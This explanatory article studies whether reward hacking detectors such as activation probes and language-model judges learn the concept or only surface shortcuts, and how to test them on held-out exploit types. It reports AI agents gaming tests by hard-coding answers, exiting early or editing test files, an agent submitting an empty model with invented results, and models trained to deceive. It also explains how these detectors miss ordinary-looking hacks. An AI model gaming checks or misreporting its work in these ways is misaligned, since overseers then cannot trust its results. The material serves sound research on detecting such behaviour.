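# Do reward hacking detectors recognize the concept or only its surface tokens?

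## What is a reward hacking detector, and what would it mean for it to recognize the concept?

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that judges a task without achieving the task's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more. The reward stands in for what the designer wants, but the two can differ. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), who built the coding benchmark *EvilGenie*, define reward hacking as optimizing the reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Researchers now use the term for any AI agent that games the check on its work, during training or after it.

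A reward hacking detector is any procedure that scores how likely a response, or the transcript of a whole run, is to contain reward hacking. An exploit type is one way of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) sorts cheating by tool-using agents into six types: reading leaked answers, tampering with the grader, skipping required steps, gaming a parser or a proxy metric, special-casing the visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation. Developers mostly build detectors from examples of exploit types they already know, but they need them to work on types they have not thought of yet, so it matters what a detector has learned from its examples.

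Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rates are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tracker seems to count somewhat more than reward hacking in the strict sense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one counted case that is closer to overreach than to tricking a grader, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was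 still using.

A low rate of cheating in one setting may not hold in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Such cheating can make a model appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task.

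### One coding task, four outcomes

Suppose a model has to write a Python function, `second_largest`, that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A test file imports the function and checks that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2, `[5, 5, 4]` gives 4, and `[-1, -7, -3]` gives -3. A runner executes the test file and records a pass if the process ends without an error. The model can read the tests and is rewarded when the runner records a pass.

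| Outcome | What the model writes | What the runner records | Does the function work on new lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | `if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2`, and the same for the other two lists | Pass | No |
| Early exit | `import sys` and `sys.exit(0)` at the top of the solution file | Pass, though no test has run | There is no function |
| Test edit | `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, then changes the expected answer in the second test from 4 to 5 | Pass | Only if the largest number appears once |
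| Honest failure | `return sorted(xs)[-2]` | Fail, on the second list | Only if the largest number appears once |

Real models produce all of these hacks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on 103 coding problems in an environment that allowed hard-coding and early exits. In the runs where the model started hacking, the hack rate ended at about 100%. The tasks in *EvilGenie* let agents hard-code the tests or edit the test files.

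The three hacks share no telltale word. The hard-coded function consists of `if`, `return` and the test lists, while the early exit is two lines that use `sys`. The hard-coded function is closer in vocabulary to the honest failure, which also defines a function and returns something from it, than to the early exit. The test edit's solution file matches the honest failure character for character, and the only difference between them is a single digit in another file.

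The actions have little in common either. Hard-coding lets every test run, the early exit stops the tests from running, and the test edit rewrites one of them. Each needs its own countermeasure. Testing on new lists would expose the hard-coding, but the early exit would pass with any lists. To catch the early exit, the runner has to count how many assertions it executed. Restoring the original test file exposes only the edit.

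The hacks are alike in that each raised the score without making the function any better at finding the second-largest number. This is a relation between an action, a score and a task, so nobody can identify it from the action alone. If the user had decided that repeated numbers should count separately, and had asked the model to correct the second test to match, the same one-digit edit would be honest work.

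Without the `[5, 5, 4]` test, the buggy function in the honest failure would pass every test. Its score would be undeserved because the remaining tests miss the bug, but the model would have done nothing to game them. A detector that flags every undeserved score would wrongly flag this response as reward hacking.

### How a detector produces a score

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. When a language model processes text, each layer holds a long vector of numbers for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. These numbers are the activations. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) has a typical recipe: give the model a prompt that contains a task and a candidate solution, and record the vector at the prompt's last token from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Call that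 vector h. A logistic probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of their products entry by entry, and b is a constant. If w·h + b comes to 0, the score p is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Training chooses w and b so that p lands near 1 on the hacked examples and near 0 on the honest ones. Some detectors put further steps in front of the classifier. The one in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) first re-expresses the activations as a sparse set of features and compresses the result.

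*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* compares different stages of a model's training on the same candidate solutions, because otherwise the probe could turn into a detector of whichever exploit the model happened to write.

The difference-in-means direction is cruder. Average the activations over the hacked examples, average them over the honest ones, and subtract:

d = mean(h over hacked examples) − mean(h over honest examples)

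The score of a new response is its projection on d, which is d·h up to a constant factor. The score has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so the user has to pick a threshold. The direction d includes every average difference between the two piles, because the procedure doesn't select the features that matter. If `sys.exit` is more common in the hacked pile, d includes the model's internal representation of `sys.exit`.

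A text monitor works from what the model wrote and did. Usually, a second language model receives the transcript and instructions, then returns a verdict or a number. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language models as reviewers because it had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript. Gabor and colleagues found a language-model judge highly effective on unambiguous cases. Such judges also influence other detectors. In *hacktrace* (2026), a detector for code generation, GPT-5.4 judged which runs were hacks, and a probe trained on judgments like these can inherit the judge's mistakes.

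The simplest text monitor is a word-count classifier. It counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in the response, uses the counts in place of h in the logistic formula, and learns one weight per word. For example, `exit` might get a large positive weight and `sorted` a negative one. The classifier can't take into account word order or how an edit affects a grader. This makes it useful, because any performance it reaches must be achievable without the concept.

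### How to tell whether the scores are any good

The standard summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A more practical measure is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of hacks the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, for example, 5% of honest responses.

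Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. For example, 5 hacks and 20 honest responses make 100 pairs of one hack and one honest response. Detector A ranks two hacks above every honest response and the other three below a single honest response. It ranks 97 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.97. Detector B ranks four hacks above every honest response and the fifth below three honest responses, so its AUROC is also 0.97. A false-alarm rate of 5% allows one false alarm among the 20 honest responses. At that rate, detector A catches all five hacks (100% recall), while detector B catches four (80%) because catching the fifth would mean three false alarms.

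In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a logistic probe and a language-model judge had nearly equal AUROCs (0.947 and 0.951), but at a 5% false-alarm rate the probe caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%.

False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks and falsely flags 5% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs of a model that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would catch about 6 of the 8 hacks and raise about 50 false alarms. In 1,000 runs of a model that cheats at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it would catch about 500 hacks and raise about 19 false alarms.

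AUROC can also mislead when it is pooled over many tasks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which studies predictors of whether code is correct, points out that a pooled AUROC mixes two abilities: telling good from bad answers to the same problem, and telling problems with many good answers from problems with few. Part of a hacking detector's AUROC could likewise come from recognizing the tasks on which models tend to cheat. Comparing only responses to the same task removes that part.

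### What the score might be tracking

Suppose someone trains a detector on hard-coding and early exits, and it separates both from honest code almost perfectly. It might be tracking particular words, a broader surface pattern that hacks tend to share, or the relation between an action and the score it inflates. All three possibilities fit the training labels equally well. Testing the detector on an exploit type absent from its training data, such as the test edit, helps distinguish them.

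If the detector tracks words, it has learned something like "`sys.exit`, or a chain of `if` statements with literal lists". The test edit contains neither, so the detector should do no better than chance on it, and may do worse because the solution file looks just like honest code. It will catch an unseen exploit only if that exploit shares vocabulary with the ones it learned from. Such detectors can be very accurate on the kinds of exploits they were built to catch. Thaman flags hacks with fixed rules, one of which flags any read of a certain folder of grader metadata. In a manual audit, 47 of 50 flagged runs were real hacks, and 50 unflagged runs contained no hacks that the rules had missed. Thaman warns, however, that the rules may not capture new exploit strategies.

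A detector might instead have learned to flag whatever looks suspicious, such as code that is odd for the task or reasoning that sounds like cheating. These cues carry over to new exploit types much better than specific words do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader. A detector that had learned to spot such reasoning would flag it whether the agent then edited a test or exited early. We would expect this kind of detector to catch new exploits that look suspicious, miss new exploits that look ordinary, and wrongly flag honest work that looks suspicious.

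If the detector tracks the relation, its score should rise for any action that lifts the measured result without serving the task, no matter how the action is worded or how innocent it sounds. The score should stay low for the test edit that the user asked for. A detector can only do this if its input contains the right information. Even a text monitor that recognizes reward hacking cannot distinguish the test edit from the honest failure if it receives only the finished solution file, because that file is identical in both cases.

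Most hacks look a little odd, so it is easy to confuse that look with the relation that makes them hacks. But real transcripts also contain hacks that look ordinary and odd-looking behavior that is not a hack. One of Thaman's tasks required an agent to train a machine-learning model and report how well it did. A DeepSeek-R1-Zero agent read the submission checker, worked out that it never loads the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", with no guilty tone for a detector to find. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, typically one that presented the exploit as ordinary efficiency. A detector should catch the empty model file if it tracks the relation, but miss it if it tracks a cheating tone.

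*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* provides the opposite case. Some of its runs come from agents that were instructed to hack and refused. The language-model judge gave these refusals a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. The paper counts this in the judge's favor, because the agents' reasoning did contain adversarial material, and leaves the refusals out of the judge's test. (The probe's test set included them, so the recall comparison above favors the judge, if anything.) High scores on refusals are reasonable for a monitor meant to flag anything suspicious, but a refusal is not a reward hack, and a detector that responded to talk of hacking would also score it highly.

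A detector recognizes the concept if its output rises when an action inflates the task's score without serving the task and falls when it does not, with the wording and general appearance held as constant as possible. Meeting this definition does not establish that a probe or monitor understands anything. Recognition can also be partial. A single weight vector w can put some weight on `sys.exit`, some on a furtive tone, and some on any trace in the activations of the relation between the action, the score and the task. A detector with that mixture would catch some new exploit types and miss others.

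## Why can a detector score almost perfectly without having learned the concept?

Training adjusts a detector until its scores match the labels, and any feature that correlates with the labels can make them match. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to capture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases of neural networks that learned shortcuts, scored well on standard tests and then failed when conditions changed a little. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

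"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, rules based on shape, position or pixel count can all score well, so the score can't show which one the network learned.

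Activation probes also take shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe had to predict the color of the node marked A in a diagram from a vision-language model's internal representation. In some regions of the image, it reached 100% accuracy by predicting the color of the patch it was given, without detecting whether that patch contained node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable".

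### Two features, one set of labels

A short argument shows why a high score cannot rule out a shortcut. Take a set of training responses. Response i has activations h_i and a label y_i, which is 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work. Training a logistic probe means finding the weights w and constant b that minimize

L(w, b) = sum over i of loss(y_i, w·h_i + b)

usually with an added penalty on large weights, which does not depend on the labels. Now take a second feature z_i, which is 1 if the prompt told the model to cheat and 0 if it did not. Suppose z_i equals y_i for every training response. Replacing y with z changes no term in the sum, so L is the same function with the same minimum. Training a detector of hacking and training a detector of instructions to cheat are then one and the same computation, and they produce the same weights.

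The difference-in-means direction and a text classifier trained on these labels have the same problem, because sorting the responses by y or by z gives the same two groups. Collecting more data the same way does not help, since y and z coincide in the new data too. Setting aside a random fifth of the data as a test set does not help either, because the detector's AUROC for hacking on that set equals its AUROC for instructions to cheat. We therefore cannot tell from a perfect 1.0 which of the two the detector learned.

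The detector may have learned the concept, the shortcut, or a mixture of the two. The labels alone don't determine which it follows on new data, which also depends on factors such as which feature is easier to read from the activations. Finding out requires testing the detector on responses where y and z differ.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two labels always match in one half of the data and are always opposite in the other. The system prompt gives a language model the value of a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code such as "L for 0, K for 1" that changes on every trial, so no letter is tied to either value.

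Each trial has a truth label, which is the secret bit, and a prescribed-answer label, which is the bit the model is supposed to report. The two labels are equal on ally trials and opposite on rival trials.

Someone who wants a probe for truth might naturally train it where the model is expected to be honest, which here means on ally trials. By the argument above, that probe is just as much a probe for the prescribed answer. The two readings make opposite predictions about rival trials, and a little algebra ties them together. Take any pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. If the probe ranks the pair correctly for truth, it ranks it wrongly for the prescribed answer, and vice versa, because the labels are swapped. With ties counted as half, the two AUROCs therefore add up to 1:

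AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

This holds for any probe trained only on ally trials, in any model. Jayabahu's measurements could only be a check on the software, and they matched the equation to within rounding error.

Jayabahu measured where a real probe falls on this line. Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and it lost points for doing the reverse. After training, it gave a false answer on every rival trial. Jayabahu then trained logistic probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs, on the same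 activations.

A score of 0.006 means the probe ranks examples almost perfectly in reverse, so the same probe detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, at 0.994. A probe with no information about the bit would score about 0.5. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The same thing happened in several other models, though not in all of them:

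| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC on rival trials, probe trained on allies only | Same, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, gives all rivals the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
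| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, gives all rivals the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the trained model gave every rival the same value regardless of the bit, yet the ally-trained probe still ranked rival trials mostly by truth. The two Llama models shared a base model and a task, and their training differed only in step size and batch size. Both outcomes occurred with identical labels, so the labels did not determine the outcome.

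The mixed probe's score of 1.000 should be discounted somewhat, because the probe had about twice as much training data (700 trials against roughly 350) and half of that data was rival trials labeled with the true bit. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials would have left the labels identical, although they might have changed which one the probe followed. In practice, the need for labeled rival trials is a more serious limit, because a developer who has not yet caught a model deceiving anyone has none to train on.

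The prompt also states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may just be reading a copy that the model carries forward. To test this, Jayabahu made a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. With the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. However, the models in this version deceived rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver failed. A probe can also read a bit that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

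### Training a new probe for every condition

The same ambiguity can make a model seem to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without altering its weights. New probes trained for each wording, using only ally trials, had truth AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as though some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. But one fixed probe, trained under a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the 14 other wordings.

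For one of these wordings, the new probe and the fixed probe both classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy, so no check on ally data could have shown which to trust. On the same rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

Developers who train a new reward hacking detector for each version of a model face the same hazard. If the AUROC drops from one version to the next, the model may have changed, or the new detector may rely on a different feature. Keeping one detector fixed only partly separates these possibilities. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit without retraining them, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in a model where newly trained probes reached 1.000. It seems best to report the AUROC of both the fixed detector and the newly trained one.

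Wording matters in other kinds of probe too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 deception probes. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied difference-in-means directions meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of wording. Directions built from different tasks under the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding more tasks under one wording would therefore make the estimate more precise, but the direction would still largely reflect the wording.

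### What can coincide with a reward hacking label

Reward hacking data contains many candidates for z, mostly because researchers often produce the hacks on purpose and take the honest examples from somewhere else. They do this because hacks are hard to collect in large numbers from models that rarely cheat.

| What coincides with the label | How it happens | A response that would pull them apart |
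|---|---|---|
| The instruction to cheat | Hacks come from prompts that ask for them, honest work from ordinary prompts | An agent refuses to hack when told to, or hacks unasked |
| The identity of the model | Hacks come from a model fine-tuned to hack, honest work from another | The hack-trained model solves a task honestly |
| Topic | Some tasks have tests that are easy to game | Honest work on an easily gamed task |
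| Length | Hard-coding three answers takes fewer lines than an algorithm | A hack as long as the honest solution |
| Format | Hacks and honest work come from datasets with different templates | Honest work in the template of the hacks |
| Talk about tests or graders | Agents that hack discuss the grader, while honest ones discuss the problem | An agent repairs a broken test at the user's request |

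A detector can score well by recognizing only the instruction to hack, even if the model sometimes disobeys it or hacks without it. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the model was told to lie" agrees with "the model lied" when half the prompts contain the instruction. It averages the share of honest answers without the instruction and the share of lies with it. The same formula works for hacking. Suppose a model hacks in 90% of runs when told to and in 2% otherwise. The agreement is (0.98 + 0.90) / 2, or 94%, and a detector that recognized only the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.94. In 1,000 runs, it would be wrong about only 60, made up of 50 honest runs with the instruction and 10 hacks without it. If a researcher discarded those 60 runs as noise, the instruction would match hacking perfectly in the rest.

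How badly such a detector fails depends on the test. If no test run includes an instruction to cheat, its AUROC drops to 0.5. If the test consists of unprompted hacks and refusals by agents that were told to hack, as in Jayabahu's rival trials, the instruction appears only in the runs without hacks, and the AUROC falls toward 0.

A detector cannot use permission to cheat as a cue if every run includes it. In *hacktrace*, all the main training and test runs had prompts that permitted cheating, and the model cheated in some of them. The researchers also tried the finished detectors on 4,000 runs without that permission, in which the model could not edit the tests. It took a shortcut in only 37 of them. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the main test data, the detectors caught 70% to 87% of the 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest runs. This is good evidence that they did not depend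 on the permission, though it comes from a single model. The researchers compared only runs on the same problem so that differences in topic could not affect the score.

The classifier in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* learned to separate the activations of a hack-trained model from those of a control model, so the model's identity is a cue.

The clearest demonstration for format and length comes from research on whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. Because the benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), Devbunova first selected user requests of matching length. The probe recognized 98.8% of the benchmark questions, but it also classified 94.5% of user requests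 as tests after a language model rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This large improvement doesn't show what the new probe learned, because its test examples came from the same sources as its training examples, and the informal "test" questions all came from one dialogue dataset. The probe might have learned to recognize the datasets, so the identification argument applies again.

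A detector can also score well by recognizing particular words and phrases that tend to accompany a concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests and were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. The researchers replaced the harmful content of test prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In one typical case, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was 99.5% accurate on the original data recognized only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When the prompts were paraphrased to remove the telltale phrasing, it recognized 96.0%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of another set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as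 the probes on the original data.

Talk about tests and graders could mislead a hacking detector in the same way, since an honest agent debugging a test suite talks about tests constantly. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misbehavior in human terms, reports a related failure. Deception probes often flagged text without deceptive intent, for instance when the model was translating a deceptive line or reciting it as an actor.

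The choice of label can also produce a misleadingly high score, even with no stray feature involved. *hacktrace* trained detectors on two versions of the label. One marked every attempt to cheat, and the other only attempts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. In the training runs where the model could edit the tests, about 97% of attempts to cheat did not meet the second definition, so that version labeled them negative, like honest work. Activation detectors trained on it had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99 for successful hacks, but only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts. Most of them ranked a typical attempt to cheat below honest work, which an evaluation on successful hacks alone would not have shown.

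### Random labels as a check

Language researchers questioned what probes learn well before anyone built one for reward hacking. A probe might predict grammatical categories accurately from a model's activations because the model represents grammar, or because the probe has memorized which words are usually nouns. To measure this kind of memorization, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and used it as the label wherever that word occurred. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

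A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, labeled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network probe did so with 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

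*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word like "love" only one label, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since its own method learned such labels with 74% accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces control tasks with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels. None of these refinements helps when two features coincide, because their labels are then identical and also have the same description length.

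Control tasks identify probes that are powerful enough to memorize. Hewitt and Liang's version also indicates how easily a probe can exploit the identity of words, because it assigns each word a random label. Researchers could do something similar for reward hacking by assigning each coding task a random label, training a probe on some runs of every task, and testing it on other runs of the same tasks. A high score would mean that the probe can easily recognize the task, so it could use topic as a shortcut if some tasks are hacked more often than others.

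Many researchers now use a simpler control, which shuffles the labels across all examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe with three possible answers had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on real labels, depending on the model, and 0.332 on shuffled labels, which is chance. The paper takes this gap as evidence that the probe depends on meaningful labels. The gap does show that the probe found something real in the activations, but shuffling breaks the labels' link to every shortcut as well as to the concept. A hacking probe that had learned only to spot `sys.exit` would also fall to chance on shuffled labels and pass this check by a wide margin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the target property.

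A control built from the suspected shortcut is harder to pass than one built from shuffled labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the probes consistently beat the shuffled-label control, which stayed near chance. The paper also compares the probes with a classifier given only the words of each scenario, and it names only three of the five plotted models as beating that classifier across most layers. Noël adapted the idea to difference-in-means directions, which have no training step that could memorize anything, by scoring a direction built to contain no information about being tested. That direction still recovered a substantial part of each published score, because the surface form of the prompts was enough to separate most test prompts from ordinary ones.

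## How does a test on held-out exploit types work, and what can it show?

The leave-one-type-out test checks whether a detector works on types of exploit that were not used to build it. A researcher builds the detector without examples of one exploit type, tests it on that type, and repeats this for every other type.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) ran this kind of test on activation probes that detect malicious prompts, holding out whole datasets instead of exploit types. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplied both training and test examples, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

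### The procedure

1. Label every hack with its exploit type, or with several types if it combines them.
2. Pick one type and set aside every hack that carries its label.
3. Set aside the tasks on which those hacks occurred, along with all honest responses to them.
4. Fit the detector on the remaining hacks and honest responses.
5. Use only this remaining data to choose the layer, the other settings and the threshold.
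6. Score the held-out hacks against the honest responses to the held-out tasks. Record the AUROC, and the recall at the threshold already chosen.
7. Start again with the next type.

The honest test responses have to come from tasks the detector did not see in training. Otherwise the detector might give them low scores because it had learned to associate those tasks with honest work, and the new exploit type would look easier to detect than it is.

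Accuracy on held-out data can depend heavily on which layer the probe reads. When Fomin held out BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the probe classified 63% of it correctly from layer 31 but only 14% from layer 25. Choosing the layer after seeing such results tunes the detector to the held-out data. Fomin's comparison of four models chose layers by average held-out accuracy, so the drops it reports are probably a little too small.

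A cleaner way to choose the layer is to hold out a second type from the remaining ones and see which layer does best on it. Ordinary cross-validation on known types may not distinguish between the options. In *hacktrace*, cross-validation gave one detector an AUROC of 0.999 regardless of how many components it combined. The selected version, with 88 components, beat the version with 44 by less than 0.0001. On the test data, the selected version scored 0.974, while the version with 44 would have scored 0.989.

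### Measuring the generalization gap

The generalization gap for a type t is the AUROC that the detector loses by not having seen that type:

gap(t) = AUROC on t, with t in training − AUROC on t, with t held out

Both AUROCs should come from the same test responses, none of which appear in training. The gap between them helps explain a low held-out score. Suppose the held-out AUROC is 0.55. If it rises only to 0.57 when the type is included in training, the type is hard for this detector even with training examples, perhaps because the detector's input omits the file that the model edited. If it rises to 0.96, the input contained the information needed to detect the type, but the detector did not learn to use it from the other types.

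Adding a type also enlarges the training set, so a fair comparison should keep the size constant. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The detector compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious ones with either other ordinary malicious prompts or prompts resembling SAA, an attack that adds an adversarial suffix to a request. On Llama-3, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector caught 0.2% of SAA attacks after the ordinary replacement and all of them after the SAA-like one. Its average recall on eleven other kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. Adding examples of one type can therefore make a detector worse at others, and the gap for that one type doesn't measure this decline.

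### An average can hide a failure

The numbers in this table are invented. They show a detector tested on five exploit types.

| Exploit type | AUROC, type in training | AUROC, type held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Early exit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Reading leaked answers | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Tampering with a timer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Test edit | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
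| Mean | 0.968 | 0.858 | 0.110 |

The detector's mean of 0.858 combines very good results on four new exploit types with results close to guessing on test edits. If a model learned to edit tests before anyone had added test edits to the training data, the detector would be of little use.

Real averages can be just as misleading. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking. For each of six datasets, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on the other five and tested it on the one held out. They did not use the held-out dataset for training, validation, or choosing the threshold and model version. The six AUROCs were 0.999, 0.984, 0.982, 0.937, 0.742 and 0.729, with a mean of 0.895. The mean before fine-tuning was 0.859, so the training seems to have helped a little. But on School of Reward Hacks, fine-tuning on the other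 five datasets lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729, the lowest of the six.

Averaging the AUROCs from each round is better than pooling the scores and computing a single AUROC. Each round has a different detector, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from another.

### Why the uncertainty should be over types

Suppose each held-out AUROC in the invented example came from 200 hacks and 200 honest responses. A standard formula for sampling error then gives the mean a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.87. This interval covers only how much the mean might change with new responses of the same five types, while a developer worries about how the detector would do on a sixth type.

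We can get closer to answering that question by resampling the types. We draw five types at random from the five, allowing repeats, average their AUROCs, and repeat this thousands of times. Some draws contain the test edit two or three times, and about a third don't contain it at all. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.70 to 0.94. With only five types, this range is rough, but it reflects the uncertainty better than 0.84 to 0.87.

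Fomin's results show the same pattern on a large scale. With about 105,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the held-out AUROC was 0.911 to 0.915. But the AUROCs for the six datasets with both malicious and benign prompts ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The interval is narrow because there were so many prompts, and the AUROC for a seventh dataset could easily fall far outside it.

Even a perfect record on a few types is weak evidence. Say that a detector passes on a type if its held-out AUROC is above 0.9, and that it passes on all k types tested. If those types were a random sample of all the exploits that matter, the share of exploits on which it would fail could still be as high as

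1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95% confidence. That is 45% for 5 types and 11% for 26. Getting it below 5% takes 59 types. Actual collections are not random samples, because they consist of exploits that somebody has already thought of, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why a threshold may fail when the ranking holds up

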